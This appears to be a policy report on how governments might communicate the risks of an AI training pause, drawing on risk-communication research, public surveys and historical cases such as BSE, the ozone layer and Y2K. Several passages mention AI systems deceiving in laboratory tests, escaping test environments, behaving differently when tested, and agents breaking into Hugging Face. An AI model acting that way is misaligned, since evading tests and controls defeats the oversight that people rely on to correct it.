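To judge a policy, people need the facts that could change their minds about it, in a form they can use. They don't need to know everything an expert knows. Choosing which facts to give them is a central problem in risk communication, the exchange of information about a danger between the people who study or manage it and the people it may affect.

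### The mental models approach

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. The mental models approach, which began at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s, compares experts' picture of a danger with the public's. In *Our Mental Models Approach* (2012), M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman argue that a message should focus on what people need to know but don't already know. They add that risk communicators break this simple rule remarkably often.

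In the first of five steps, researchers map what experts know in an influence diagram, with arrows from each factor to whatever it affects. In a diagram for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, one arrow runs from cracks in the floor to the amount of gas that gets in, and another from that amount to the chance of lung cancer.

The researchers then interview members of the public, using open questions so that people can answer in their own words. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology) that people assumed radon lingers in a house like toxic waste, when householders can readily fix the problem. Anyone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, since a bad result would only mean that the house is ruined.

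Researchers can uncover a misunderstanding in a few interviews but can't learn whether 5% or 50% of people share it, so the third step is a larger survey to measure the gaps in people's understanding. The fourth is to write a message that fills the important gaps. Finally, the researchers test the message, for example by asking readers to say whatever comes to mind as they read, and rewrite it wherever readers misunderstand it.

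Experts can also have gaps in their knowledge. In Kenya, food safety experts didn't know that shoppers avoided disinfected chicken because they feared the chemicals. People interviewed about an AI pause might likewise raise a question that AI researchers had left out of their diagram, such as who would check the inspectors' work.

### When is a message good enough?

In a guide for the FDA, the American agency that regulates medicines, Fischhoff proposes that a message is adequate if it contains the information people need for their decision, if they can find that information, and if they understand it well enough to choose soundly. A fact belongs in the message if it might change the choices of a significant fraction of those people. Courts in about half of American states apply a similar standard to what doctors must tell patients.

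Fischhoff's example is an operation on an artery in the neck that lowers the risk of a stroke. Researchers listed ten dangers of the surgery and estimated what share of patients should refuse it after learning of each one. The risk of death would put off 15%, a stroke 5% and facial paralysis 3%, but broken teeth would put off only one patient in 10,000. For most patients, the top three are enough. Doctors shouldn't hide the other seven, but if they give all ten equal space, patients may miss the three that matter.

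An accurate message can also fail to address people's concerns. Fischhoff describes a comparison of public messages about childhood vaccines with the concerns of first-time mothers. Vaccine sceptics addressed those concerns better than public health officials did, partly because the officials left their own view of vaccine safety out of their messages. The mothers' search terms were also more likely to lead them to the sceptics' websites.

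### The facts that could change a vote on a pause

Suppose a government proposes a two-year ban on companies training models larger than today's. The break-even calculation used to weigh the costs of a pause can also show voters which facts matter most.

Imagine a voter who, as in the earlier example, puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks the pause would lower it by 1 percentage point. She expects the pause to cost $1,000 per person, and expects AI to lower the yearly death rate only slightly, from 1% to 0.99%. If a life is valued at $10 million, the pause has to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points to justify the money and by another 0.02 to make up for two years of lost medical progress, or 0.03 in total. She expects a much larger reduction than that, so she should support the pause. The table shows what happens if she learns that one of her assumptions was wrong, with risk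 figures in percentage points.

| What the voter learns | Fall in risk she expects | Fall in risk needed | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 0.03 | Support |
| The pause costs $10,000 per person | 1 | 0.12 | Support |
| The risk of extinction is 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | Oppose |
| Another country will build the same system on the same date | 0 | 0.03 | Oppose |
| AI would have halved the death rate | 1 | 1.01 | Oppose, narrowly |

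The price could rise tenfold without changing her mind, but any of the other three facts would change it. A leaflet that gave the price to the nearest dollar and left out other countries would fail Fischhoff's first test. Voters who start from other assumptions will need other facts, and the calculation ignores things many people care about, such as personal freedom and future generations. Allowing for that, most people would need answers to seven questions:

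- **How would the harm come about?** A voter who doesn't know how people could lose control of an AI system can't tell why anyone would want to halt training.
- **How likely do experts think it is, and why do they disagree?** A single number isn't enough, because a voter who hears only from the most worried experts, or only from the least worried, could reach the opposite conclusion.
- **What would the policy forbid?** Someone who wrongly thinks that this pause would take away today's chatbots might oppose it for that reason alone.
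- **Would it work?** That depends on whether other countries also stop, whether inspectors can catch cheats, and whether researchers can use two years to make AI safer.
- **What are the alternatives?** They include audits, licensing, better defences and doing nothing. Doing nothing also carries a risk, because companies would go on building more capable models.
- **What would it cost, and who would pay?** Patients waiting for new treatments could lose far more than the average taxpayer.
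- **What would end it?** A pause that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it is very different from one that lasts until officials are satisfied.

The government can leave most technical facts out of its main message, because they wouldn't change many votes. Few people need to know that a threshold is 10^25 operations if they know it covers only the largest models and doesn't affect home computers. A university laboratory does need the number, so the government should publish it where specialists can find it. The names of chips and the mathematics of neural networks can go in the same place.

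People need to know at least one technical fact, which is that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Otherwise, a voter might reasonably assume that AI can do only what it was programmed to do.

### What sceptical members of the public said

Some people do make that assumption. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans, recruited online, whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and why. In its previous survey, 59% had agreed and 26% had disagreed. This time, 342 people disagreed. One researcher sorted their explanations into themes, sometimes placing one explanation under several, and a second researcher checked the sorting.

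| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Hardly anyone objected that extinction sounds like science fiction, though campaigners often worry that it does. The most common objection was about priorities, and the statement may have prompted it by placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The younger half of respondents gave this reason more often (43.3%) than the older half (27.8%). Many named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Someone who objects to the priority the statement gives AI may still want rules on it.

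Better information could help more with people who expected to keep control of AI, several of whom thought that a machine can't act unless a person tells it to. The "not yet" answers also don't address whether people would have time to act once AI could cause extinction. AI may not be able to do that today, but that's a reason to wait only if there would be time to act later.

These explanations may not be the real reasons, since people often justify a gut feeling afterwards. The sample was small and not representative of the country. The survey also took place long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would make it harder now to say that AI does only what people tell it to.

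*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a study that gave members of the public scenarios in which AI fails, after eight experts had assessed what was going wrong in each one. Participants came up with a wide range of risks to society, whereas earlier work had suggested that many people know of only a few. People may think of more dangers when they are given a concrete situation. If so, a government should show them what a pause would mean for a hospital or a school before asking what they think of it.

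### Does more information produce agreement?

Many scientists blame public disagreement on ignorance. This view, known as the deficit model, implies that people would agree with experts if they knew what experts know. On AI, that raises the question of which experts they would agree with. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 Americans and 1,000 AI researchers, in which the researchers were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects, especially on medicine, education and the economy.

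Experts who know more about AI safety research are less likely to believe that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who tended either to see AI as a tool that people can control or to see future AI as an agent that they may not be able to control. Among experts who knew little about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 41% agreed that we can always just turn off such an AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

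Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to study safety, so the worry may come first. The survey also included a small test of the deficit model. Each expert read one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions changed very little, and the changes could not be distinguished from chance.

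A longer test gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom had excellent forecasting records, worked together to find out why they disagreed. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk.

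Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

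*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments on podcasts, also traces the dispute about extinction to beliefs about cause and effect, and finds little disagreement about moral values. New evidence could in principle settle such a dispute. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put little trust in long theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The July breach was such a demonstration, though nobody has reported whether it did.

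Information can even create disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, co-written by the event's main speaker, Nate Soares, shows that familiarity with the subject made little difference to people's estimates of the risk beforehand. Afterwards, 9 of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Ten people are too few to show a trend among experts, but an hour of shared discussion clearly didn't bring the audience's views closer together. In other fields too, only about a third of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported a change in beliefs, and another 41% said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

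People can agree about a policy without agreeing about the risk, however. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and a worrier puts it at 20%, and both think a policy would remove a tenth of it. They would disagree about the two-year pause, which has to lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile, because the sceptic expects a fall of only 0.012 points and the worrier expects 2. But both should support an audit scheme that cost $100 per person and delayed nothing, since it would need to lower the risk by only 0.001 points. A government that explains its policy clearly can help people find out whether their disagreement about the risk matters to the decision.

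### How to state deep uncertainty

When estimates range from 0.12% to 20%, an average would hide how little anyone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others. Only one side definitely has a star, so the chance of rolling one is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so the chance is at most 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

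The same method can break down an expert's estimate of AI risk. Let C be the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, N the strength of the evidence against it, and I the expert's ignorance, so that the three add up to 1. In Lohn's examples, the single probability works out as:

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a 25% probability of catastrophe. An expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 gives the same probability. The first has good grounds for thinking a catastrophe unlikely, but the second has almost no evidence either way and so can't rule one out. Lohn advises also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

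Words for probability can mislead as much as numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives these words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very unlikely" means 10% or less. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested these phrases, readers interpreted them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. Even so, the scale would suit extinction badly, because a 5% chance that everyone dies would count as "very unlikely", and many readers would take that to mean they could stop worrying.

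The IPCC also states its confidence separately, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. A government could do the same in plain language. It might say that many researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, that some forecasters put the chance of a comparable catastrophe this century far below 1%, and that confidence in these figures is low because nothing like this has happened before.

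Officials may fear that such an admission would make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in four experiments and on the BBC News website, with texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Giving a numerical range had only a minor effect on trust, and people's existing opinions on a subject didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr et al., 2023) surveyed 10,519 people about Covid-19 statistics. A range may have made people trust the number slightly less, but it didn't affect their trust in the source.

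People react differently to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In small discussion groups about breast cancer screening, a range confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information. A government should therefore test its wording on people with different levels of schooling.

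Most of these studies used fairly narrow ranges for quantities researchers can measure. Estimates of extinction risk differ more than a hundredfold, and people may react differently to expert disagreement that wide. But a government that gave one confident figure would put public trust at greater risk, because anyone could find a well-known expert who rejects that figure.

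## How did governments explain earlier technological dangers that few people could see?

Governments have a mixed record of explaining dangers that people can't see for themselves. They did worst when they hid their plans or promised more safety than the evidence supported, and best when they let outsiders check the facts. No earlier case matches AI closely, mainly because scientists had usually measured part of the danger before governments acted.

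### Nuclear war and *Protect and Survive*

By the 1970s, scientists knew from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and hundreds of test explosions how a nuclear weapon kills. Most people could imagine the blast, but few could judge how dangerous the fallout (the radioactive dust that drifts down afterwards) would be, or whether their house would protect them from it.

The British government prepared a booklet of advice on surviving a nuclear attack, called *Protect and Survive*, but at first did not release it to the public. In February 1980, the MP David Alton asked in Parliament why the public could not have it. William Whitelaw, the home secretary, replied that the government had printed 2,250 copies and sent most of them to departments, councils, and police and fire chiefs (Hansard, 1980). Officials had planned to give the booklet to every household only if war seemed close, alongside television and radio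 broadcasts. Fonts In Use's *Protect and Survive nuclear attack guide* recounts that they hastily put it on sale later that year under pressure from the media.

The Home Office's *Protect and Survive* (1980) told readers how to make their homes and families "as safe as possible" under nuclear attack. It explained how to build a lean-to shelter from doors, suitcases and cushions, and how to whitewash windows, according to History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020). This advice had some basis in physics. Whitewash reflects heat, and thick walls block radiation. Fallout also weakens quickly, by roughly a factor of ten each time its age increases sevenfold. If the radiation level is 100 units one hour after the explosion, it falls to about 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. A family whose house survived the blast could avoid most of the radiation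 by staying inside.

People who read the advice in peacetime mostly mocked it. *How to survive a nuclear war* (2013), a blog post, argues that the booklet made the government seem ready to accept nuclear war as an option. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rose sharply, and up to a quarter of a million people marched through London. NATO's decision in December 1979 to station new American missiles in Britain also contributed. The protests didn't change nuclear policy, but in 1982 the government had to call off a national civil defence exercise after many councils refused to take part.

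A government that published advice on surviving an AI disaster could expect a similar reaction, with people asking why it was letting companies build something so dangerous. The government would also have less advice to give than the Home Office, which knew what a bomb does to a house. Nobody knows what a household should do if people lose control of a very capable AI system.

### Gene-splicing and a citizens' board in Cambridge

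In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a harmless bacterium could acquire a gene that made it cause disease, then escape from the laboratory, although nobody had seen this happen. The researchers voluntarily stopped certain experiments in 1974, and about 150 of them met in California in February 1975 to agree on conditions for resuming them.

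The argument reached the public when Harvard University planned a special laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes two city council hearings in June and July 1976, both before overflowing audiences. At the second, councillors voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two strictest of four containment levels, P3 and P4. They also asked for a board to examine the danger.

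Some people wanted a board of supporters and opponents with a few neutral citizens. In a letter that August, the City of Cambridge (1976) explained that the city manager had rejected this because he thought it would create antagonism. He chose ordinary residents instead and asked them only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city.

According to Cambridge Day, the panel had seven members, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under national safety guidelines, with some extra precautions.

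The council accepted the recommendations in February 1977, according to a Harvard Crimson report, *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The council ruled out experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory and created a five-member committee to oversee all such research in the city. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*, George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board's members had "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed.

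The moratorium lasted about seven months instead of three. That gives some support to Nick Bostrom's worry that temporary pauses tend to grow, but this one did end, probably because a specific group had a specific question to answer. Another Crimson article, *Town-Gown Relations*, called the council's action an important precedent for citizen control over science. The precedent had an obvious gap, since a biologist who couldn't do an experiment in Cambridge could do it in another city.

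Of these cases, this one is the most similar to AI in its evidence, because researchers themselves raised the alarm about an accident that had never happened. But they could reduce the danger by using weakened bacteria and sealed rooms, and little money depended on the result. AI companies have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, and their most capable models must connect to outside systems to be useful.

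### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could drift up to the ozone layer and break apart in strong ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom released could destroy thousands of ozone molecules, so more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground.

The two chemists warned at a press conference that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They also called for a boycott of sprays that contained CFCs, which gave the public an easy way to respond.

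The United States banned non-essential CFCs in spray cans in 1978, as *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts, but worldwide use in refrigerators and air conditioners still grew. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica. Two years later, before scientists had established what caused the hole, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that at first required countries to cut their use of CFCs by about half. Governments later tightened it to a full phase-out as the evidence became stronger.

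Some officials took ozone loss less seriously. In 1987, the American interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Critics mocked the suggestion, much as the British had mocked the advice about whitewash.

The American public was not especially alarmed about ozone depletion. In a poll taken several months after the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, ozone ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, according to Pielke in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. Fewer than half of Americans expressed "serious concern" about it, and farm runoff worried them more. Pielke concludes that governments can take significant action on an issue even if it isn't a top public priority. That matters for AI, which few American voters rank among their top issues.

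But governments had help from DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs. In 1987 the company told Congress that the science was not yet conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. A year later it announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company that expects to sell the replacement has less reason to fight a ban, and Maxwell (1997) argues that DuPont's pursuit of its own economic interests shaped the treaty, along with the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

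The Montreal Protocol resembles MIRI's plan for AI chips in some ways. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the treaty's members restricted trade with countries that had not joined. The big difference is that CFCs had equal substitutes, since a refrigerator with another coolant keeps food just as cold. Narrow medical AI could replace some of what people hope to get from superintelligence, but the companies trying to build superintelligence would not see it as an equal substitute.

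### BSE and the cost of reassurance

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in 1986. This fatal brain disease spread through cattle feed that contained the remains of infected animals. Scrapie, a similar disease, had affected sheep for more than 200 years without any known harm to people, so officials expected BSE to be harmless to them too.

In 1989, a group of scientists advising the British government judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In 1990, a cat died of a similar disease, which showed that BSE might be able to pass to other species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

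The government also took precautions, such as banning cattle brains and other risky parts from human food. But if officials tell everyone that beef is safe anyway, a slaughterhouse worker has little reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord.

In March 1996, ministers announced that BSE had probably passed to people. Many shoppers stopped buying beef, and other European countries refused to import British beef. Nobody knew how many people would die. One projection published in 2000 ranged from 63 to 136,000 deaths. Britain has had 178 so far, but officials in the 1980s could not have known the toll would be so low.

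Lord Phillips, a senior judge, chaired an inquiry that took 30 months and filled 16 volumes. He said that constant reassurances had misled the public, according to The Independent. The inquiry found that ministers and their officials had sincerely thought the risk was remote and had been anxious to prevent an overreaction, not that ministers had lied. Many had felt "in their heart of hearts" that people would never catch the disease, so they seem to have reassured themselves as well.

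The inquiry drew two conclusions that apply to AI. The first was that "uncertainty can justify action", so a government can take precautions before it has proof. The second was that expert advisers should not understate a risk for fear of alarming the public. Advisers who privately put the risk from AI at 10% but called it "remote" in public would be repeating that mistake.

The government later set up the Food Standards Agency. Just Food credited it with giving the independent, straightforward advice that was missing during the crisis. Before that, the same ministry had been responsible for both the safety of beef and the prosperity of farmers. A government that assesses the danger of AI while trying to win an AI race has a similar conflict of interest.

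BSE differs from AI in that scientists could examine infected cattle and feed infected tissue to other animals. But the disease develops so slowly that they had to wait years to find out whether people could catch it. Meanwhile, people kept eating beef, much as they now keep using AI while researchers argue about where it may lead.

### "GM Nation?"

Distrust outlasted the BSE crisis. *The origins of the debate*, an account of Britain's argument over genetically modified (GM) crops, lists BSE among several government and corporate failures that seem to have shaped public attitudes. It also describes a government preoccupied with regaining lost trust. The New Statesman's *New Times* (2003) judged that by June 2003 the public was inclined to believe the opposite of whatever the government said about GM.

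Scientists had not found that approved GM foods made people ill, though environmental groups complained about a lack of independent health studies. Scientists knew less about how GM crops affected farmland wildlife. The British government, which seemed ready to approve the crops, spent £500,000 on a national debate called "GM Nation?". A steering group of supporters, opponents and undecided people oversaw the debate.

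About 600 meetings took place in June and July. People sent in about 37,000 feedback forms, and the website recorded almost 3 million hits, according to the Open University. More than half of participants said GM crops should not be introduced under any circumstances, according to a BBC report reprinted in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*.

The 37,000 forms amounted to only roughly one for every 1,600 people in Britain, and anyone with strong feelings could choose to send one. The organisers had anticipated this problem, so they ran ten smaller discussion groups without people who already knew a lot about GM or had taken part in the controversy. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate so that organisers could compare its members with the more committed people at public meetings.

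Researchers from three institutions observed the GM debate from behind the scenes and collected data for a year. They called it an important experiment but concluded that it had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling in Britain, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk was also a poor guide to public opinion.

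The timing was also poor, because the results of the government's own field trials did not come out until the autumn. They showed that two of the three kinds of GM crop were worse for wildlife than conventional ones, although many people had expected the results to favour GM crops. In 2004, the government approved one type of GM maize with conditions, but its maker then decided not to sell it in Britain.

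The Cambridge board was more useful to the politicians who had to decide. Its seven members had four months to study one question, while "GM Nation?" invited everyone to discuss a whole technology over a summer. "GM Nation?" also attracted the most worried and most enthusiastic people, and an open debate on AI would probably do the same. But seven people can't represent a country either. Modern citizens' assemblies try to solve both problems by choosing a larger group by lot. A debate on AI would also differ from the one on GM food because people can't avoid the danger from AI by shopping differently.

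### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from 99, which gives 39. In 2000, it would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. Programmers understood this fault and knew when it would matter, but not how many systems contained it or how far a failure in one company would spread to others.

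In February 1999, a US Senate special committee warned in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that there was no national plan to keep essential services running. It also criticised company directors for treating the problem as purely technical and not needing their attention.

American officials then helped organisations find and fix their faults. Congress had already reduced the legal risk for companies that shared information in good faith. The Food and Drug Administration put information about medical devices online. Banks checked whether telephone companies were ready, telephone companies checked the power companies, and the results became public. Congressman Stephen Horn graded federal agencies in quarterly report cards.

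Officials also tried to prevent panic. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) notes that John Koskinen, who led the American government's Y2K effort, was consistently optimistic. Alan Greenspan, the head of the central bank, emphasized how well prepared private industry was. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), credits him with helping to keep people from hoarding goods or selling their investments.

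The committee counted hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. Some American health payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. The United States had spent about $100 billion, or roughly $360 per person. The federal government spent $8.5 billion of that. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $200 billion, which was Koskinen's figure, to $500 billion.

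The Y2K case shows that governments can get rival companies to cooperate on a technical danger within a few years. AI would be harder to organise around, because it has no deadline and no known fix. Engineers in 1999 could set a computer's clock forward to see whether a program failed, but researchers can't run an equivalent test on an AI system that nobody has built yet.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

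Before the year 2000 date change, critics could say that the danger was exaggerated. When few serious problems followed, they could cite that as proof, while people who had spent years on repairs could cite it as proof that the repairs had worked.

A small calculation shows why the calm settled so little. Suppose someone in 1999 thought there was a 50% chance that the fault would cause a disaster if nobody repaired it. She also thought that, with repairs, a serious fault would still leave a 90% chance of a quiet New Year. If the fault was never serious, a quiet New Year was certain. After the quiet New Year, her estimate that the danger had been real should be:

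(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

She has learned almost nothing, and would learn much more from a country that made no repairs. If a serious fault would leave such a country only a 20% chance of a quiet New Year, and its New Year was quiet anyway, her estimate of the chance that the fault was serious should drop to about 17%.

Italy, Spain and Russia come closest to that test, since they spent less per person than the United States and still had few problems. This is the best evidence that Americans overspent, but according to the Senate committee, these countries were not really unprepared. Latecomers used software tools and lessons from countries that had started earlier, and multinational companies repaired their systems wherever they operated. Many organisations turned their clocks back or kept extra staff ready to do the work by hand. Some also depended less on computers.

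There may also have been more faults than anyone reported. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to an international monitoring centre, even though reliable news services had described many there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

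Some of the warnings were wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small computers inside machines, to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Much of the money spent checking those chips led to no repairs, although nobody could have known that without testing some of them.

Horn, who also chaired a House subcommittee on the Y2K problem, defended the spending by arguing that private companies had spent heavily too, and that their directors would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). This is weak evidence, because directors who fear lawsuits, or who see every competitor spending money, can easily overspend together.

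Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* criticizes the Senate committee for not looking deeply into whether the money had been well spent. The committee said the effort was justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. That is a fair way to judge a decision made under uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether $60 billion would have worked as well as $100 billion. It was almost certainly right to repair banking and payroll programs that failed when engineers moved the clock forward, but the case for paying to inspect every machine is much weaker.

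A successful AI pause would be even harder to judge. If the whole world stopped building more capable models and no disaster followed, no country would have carried on to provide a comparison. Supporters would say the pause had saved everyone, and opponents would say people had died because it delayed medical progress. A government could make that argument a little less circular by publishing in advance what it expected to find during the pause, such as how often existing models evade their controls in tests, and which results would show that it had been too cautious.

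### Which lessons have exceptions?

BSE is the usual example of how false reassurance destroys trust. Officials also reassured the public about the year 2000 problem, but this did them no harm because they were right and could point to checks by outsiders. Reassurance becomes dangerous when it goes beyond the evidence, though whether it then damages trust depends partly on luck. If BSE had never passed to people, Gummer's beefburger would have been equally poor evidence that beef was safe, but hardly anyone would remember it. A government may therefore have kept public trust through luck rather than honesty.

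Silence can also reduce trust. The Home Office kept *Protect and Survive* from the public. This gave no one false reassurance, but it still looked bad when the booklet came out, partly because officials had no time to explain what it was for. If a government has an emergency plan for shutting down AI systems, it would do better to publish the outline now than to have a journalist find it.

Advice has to be effective as well as easy to follow, and it has to come from the people who can do most about the danger. The boycott of spray cans supports another common lesson, that advice must be usable, since anyone could join it easily. But *Protect and Survive* also gave practical instructions, down to the suitcases and cushions, and readers didn't believe that following them would save their families. They thought the government should be preventing a war instead.

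Sometimes the public doesn't need advice on what to do. The Montreal Protocol worked mainly because a few manufacturers changed what they made, and most people noticed no difference when they bought their next refrigerator. Most AI policies would work similarly. A household can't audit a frontier model, so instructions should go to developers, chipmakers and officials, and the public should be told what those people must do and who will check that they do it.

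The year 2000 problem also suggests that successful prevention looks like a false alarm, though this seems to be true only when nobody can observe the danger directly. Few people call the Montreal Protocol a waste of effort, because scientists had photographed the hole in the ozone layer from space and could measure the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere falling after the treaty took effect.

Some alarms are false, or nearly so. Recombinant DNA proved far safer than many biologists had feared, and American officials began relaxing the national guidelines within a few years. Hardly anyone regards the Cambridge board's caution as a scandal, because the board had allowed most of the research to continue and so did little harm. A worldwide halt on AI that proved unnecessary would do much more harm, and its supporters should expect more criticism.

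### What scientists could measure

In most of these cases, officials could point to something that had already happened, even if they argued about what it meant.

| Danger | What people could measure or observe beforehand | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Damage to two cities, and the effects of many test explosions | Whether war would come, and how many weapons it would involve |
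| Recombinant DNA | No known accident | Whether altered bacteria could spread disease |
| Ozone loss | CFCs in the air, chlorine reactions in the laboratory, and from 1985 the Antarctic hole | How fast the ozone layer would thin worldwide |
| BSE | Sick cattle, and from 1990 a sick cat | Whether people could catch it, and how many would die |
| Year 2000 problem | Programs that failed when engineers set the clock forward | How far failures would spread |
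| GM crops | Effects on wildlife in field trials | Long-term effects of growing them widely |
| Extinction from AI | Deception in laboratory tests, and agents that escaped from test environments | Whether a far more capable system would do irreversible harm |

The danger from AI does have precursors, and since the Hugging Face breach they are no longer confined to laboratories, but nobody can calculate the final harm from them. Chemists could estimate how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy, and doctors could estimate how many skin cancers would follow. There is no comparable way to calculate the probability of extinction from a training run of 10^25 operations. A compute threshold is therefore a much rougher tool than a limit on CFCs, and a government should say so when it proposes one.

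Unlike CFCs, an AI system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A long series of reassuring tests would therefore be weaker evidence about AI than it was about the year 2000 problem.

The chance to correct a mistake matters even more. British officials were wrong about BSE for years, but they could still remove infected cattle from the food supply and hold an inquiry afterwards. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. If people permanently lost control of AI, they could not correct the mistake, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence than governments needed in the past. It doesn't justify acting on any evidence, however weak, because one can imagine a way for almost any new technology to end in disaster.

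Cambridge shows how a government can handle a danger before anyone has measured an early sign of it. Before any accident had happened, the council temporarily stopped only the riskier experiments while the board did its work, then let most of them resume under supervision. That approach depended on being able to sort experiments by risk before anyone carried them out. AI developers can do this only roughly, because they sometimes discover what a model can do after they have trained it.

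## What happens when people are told that AI could cause extinction?

Telling people that AI could cause extinction usually makes them rate that danger somewhat higher, at least for the next few minutes. It does much less to make them rank AI above their other worries, and researchers have rarely measured whether it makes anyone act. Most of the experiments took place before the Hugging Face breach.

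### Dread, distance and fear

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of dangers, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new each one was and how much control people had over it. Most of these qualities fell into two groups, which Slovic called "dread" and "unknown". Dangers rate high on dread when they feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on unknown when they are new, hard to observe and slow to take effect. People wanted the strictest regulation for the dangers they dreaded most, even if those dangers killed few people in a normal year.

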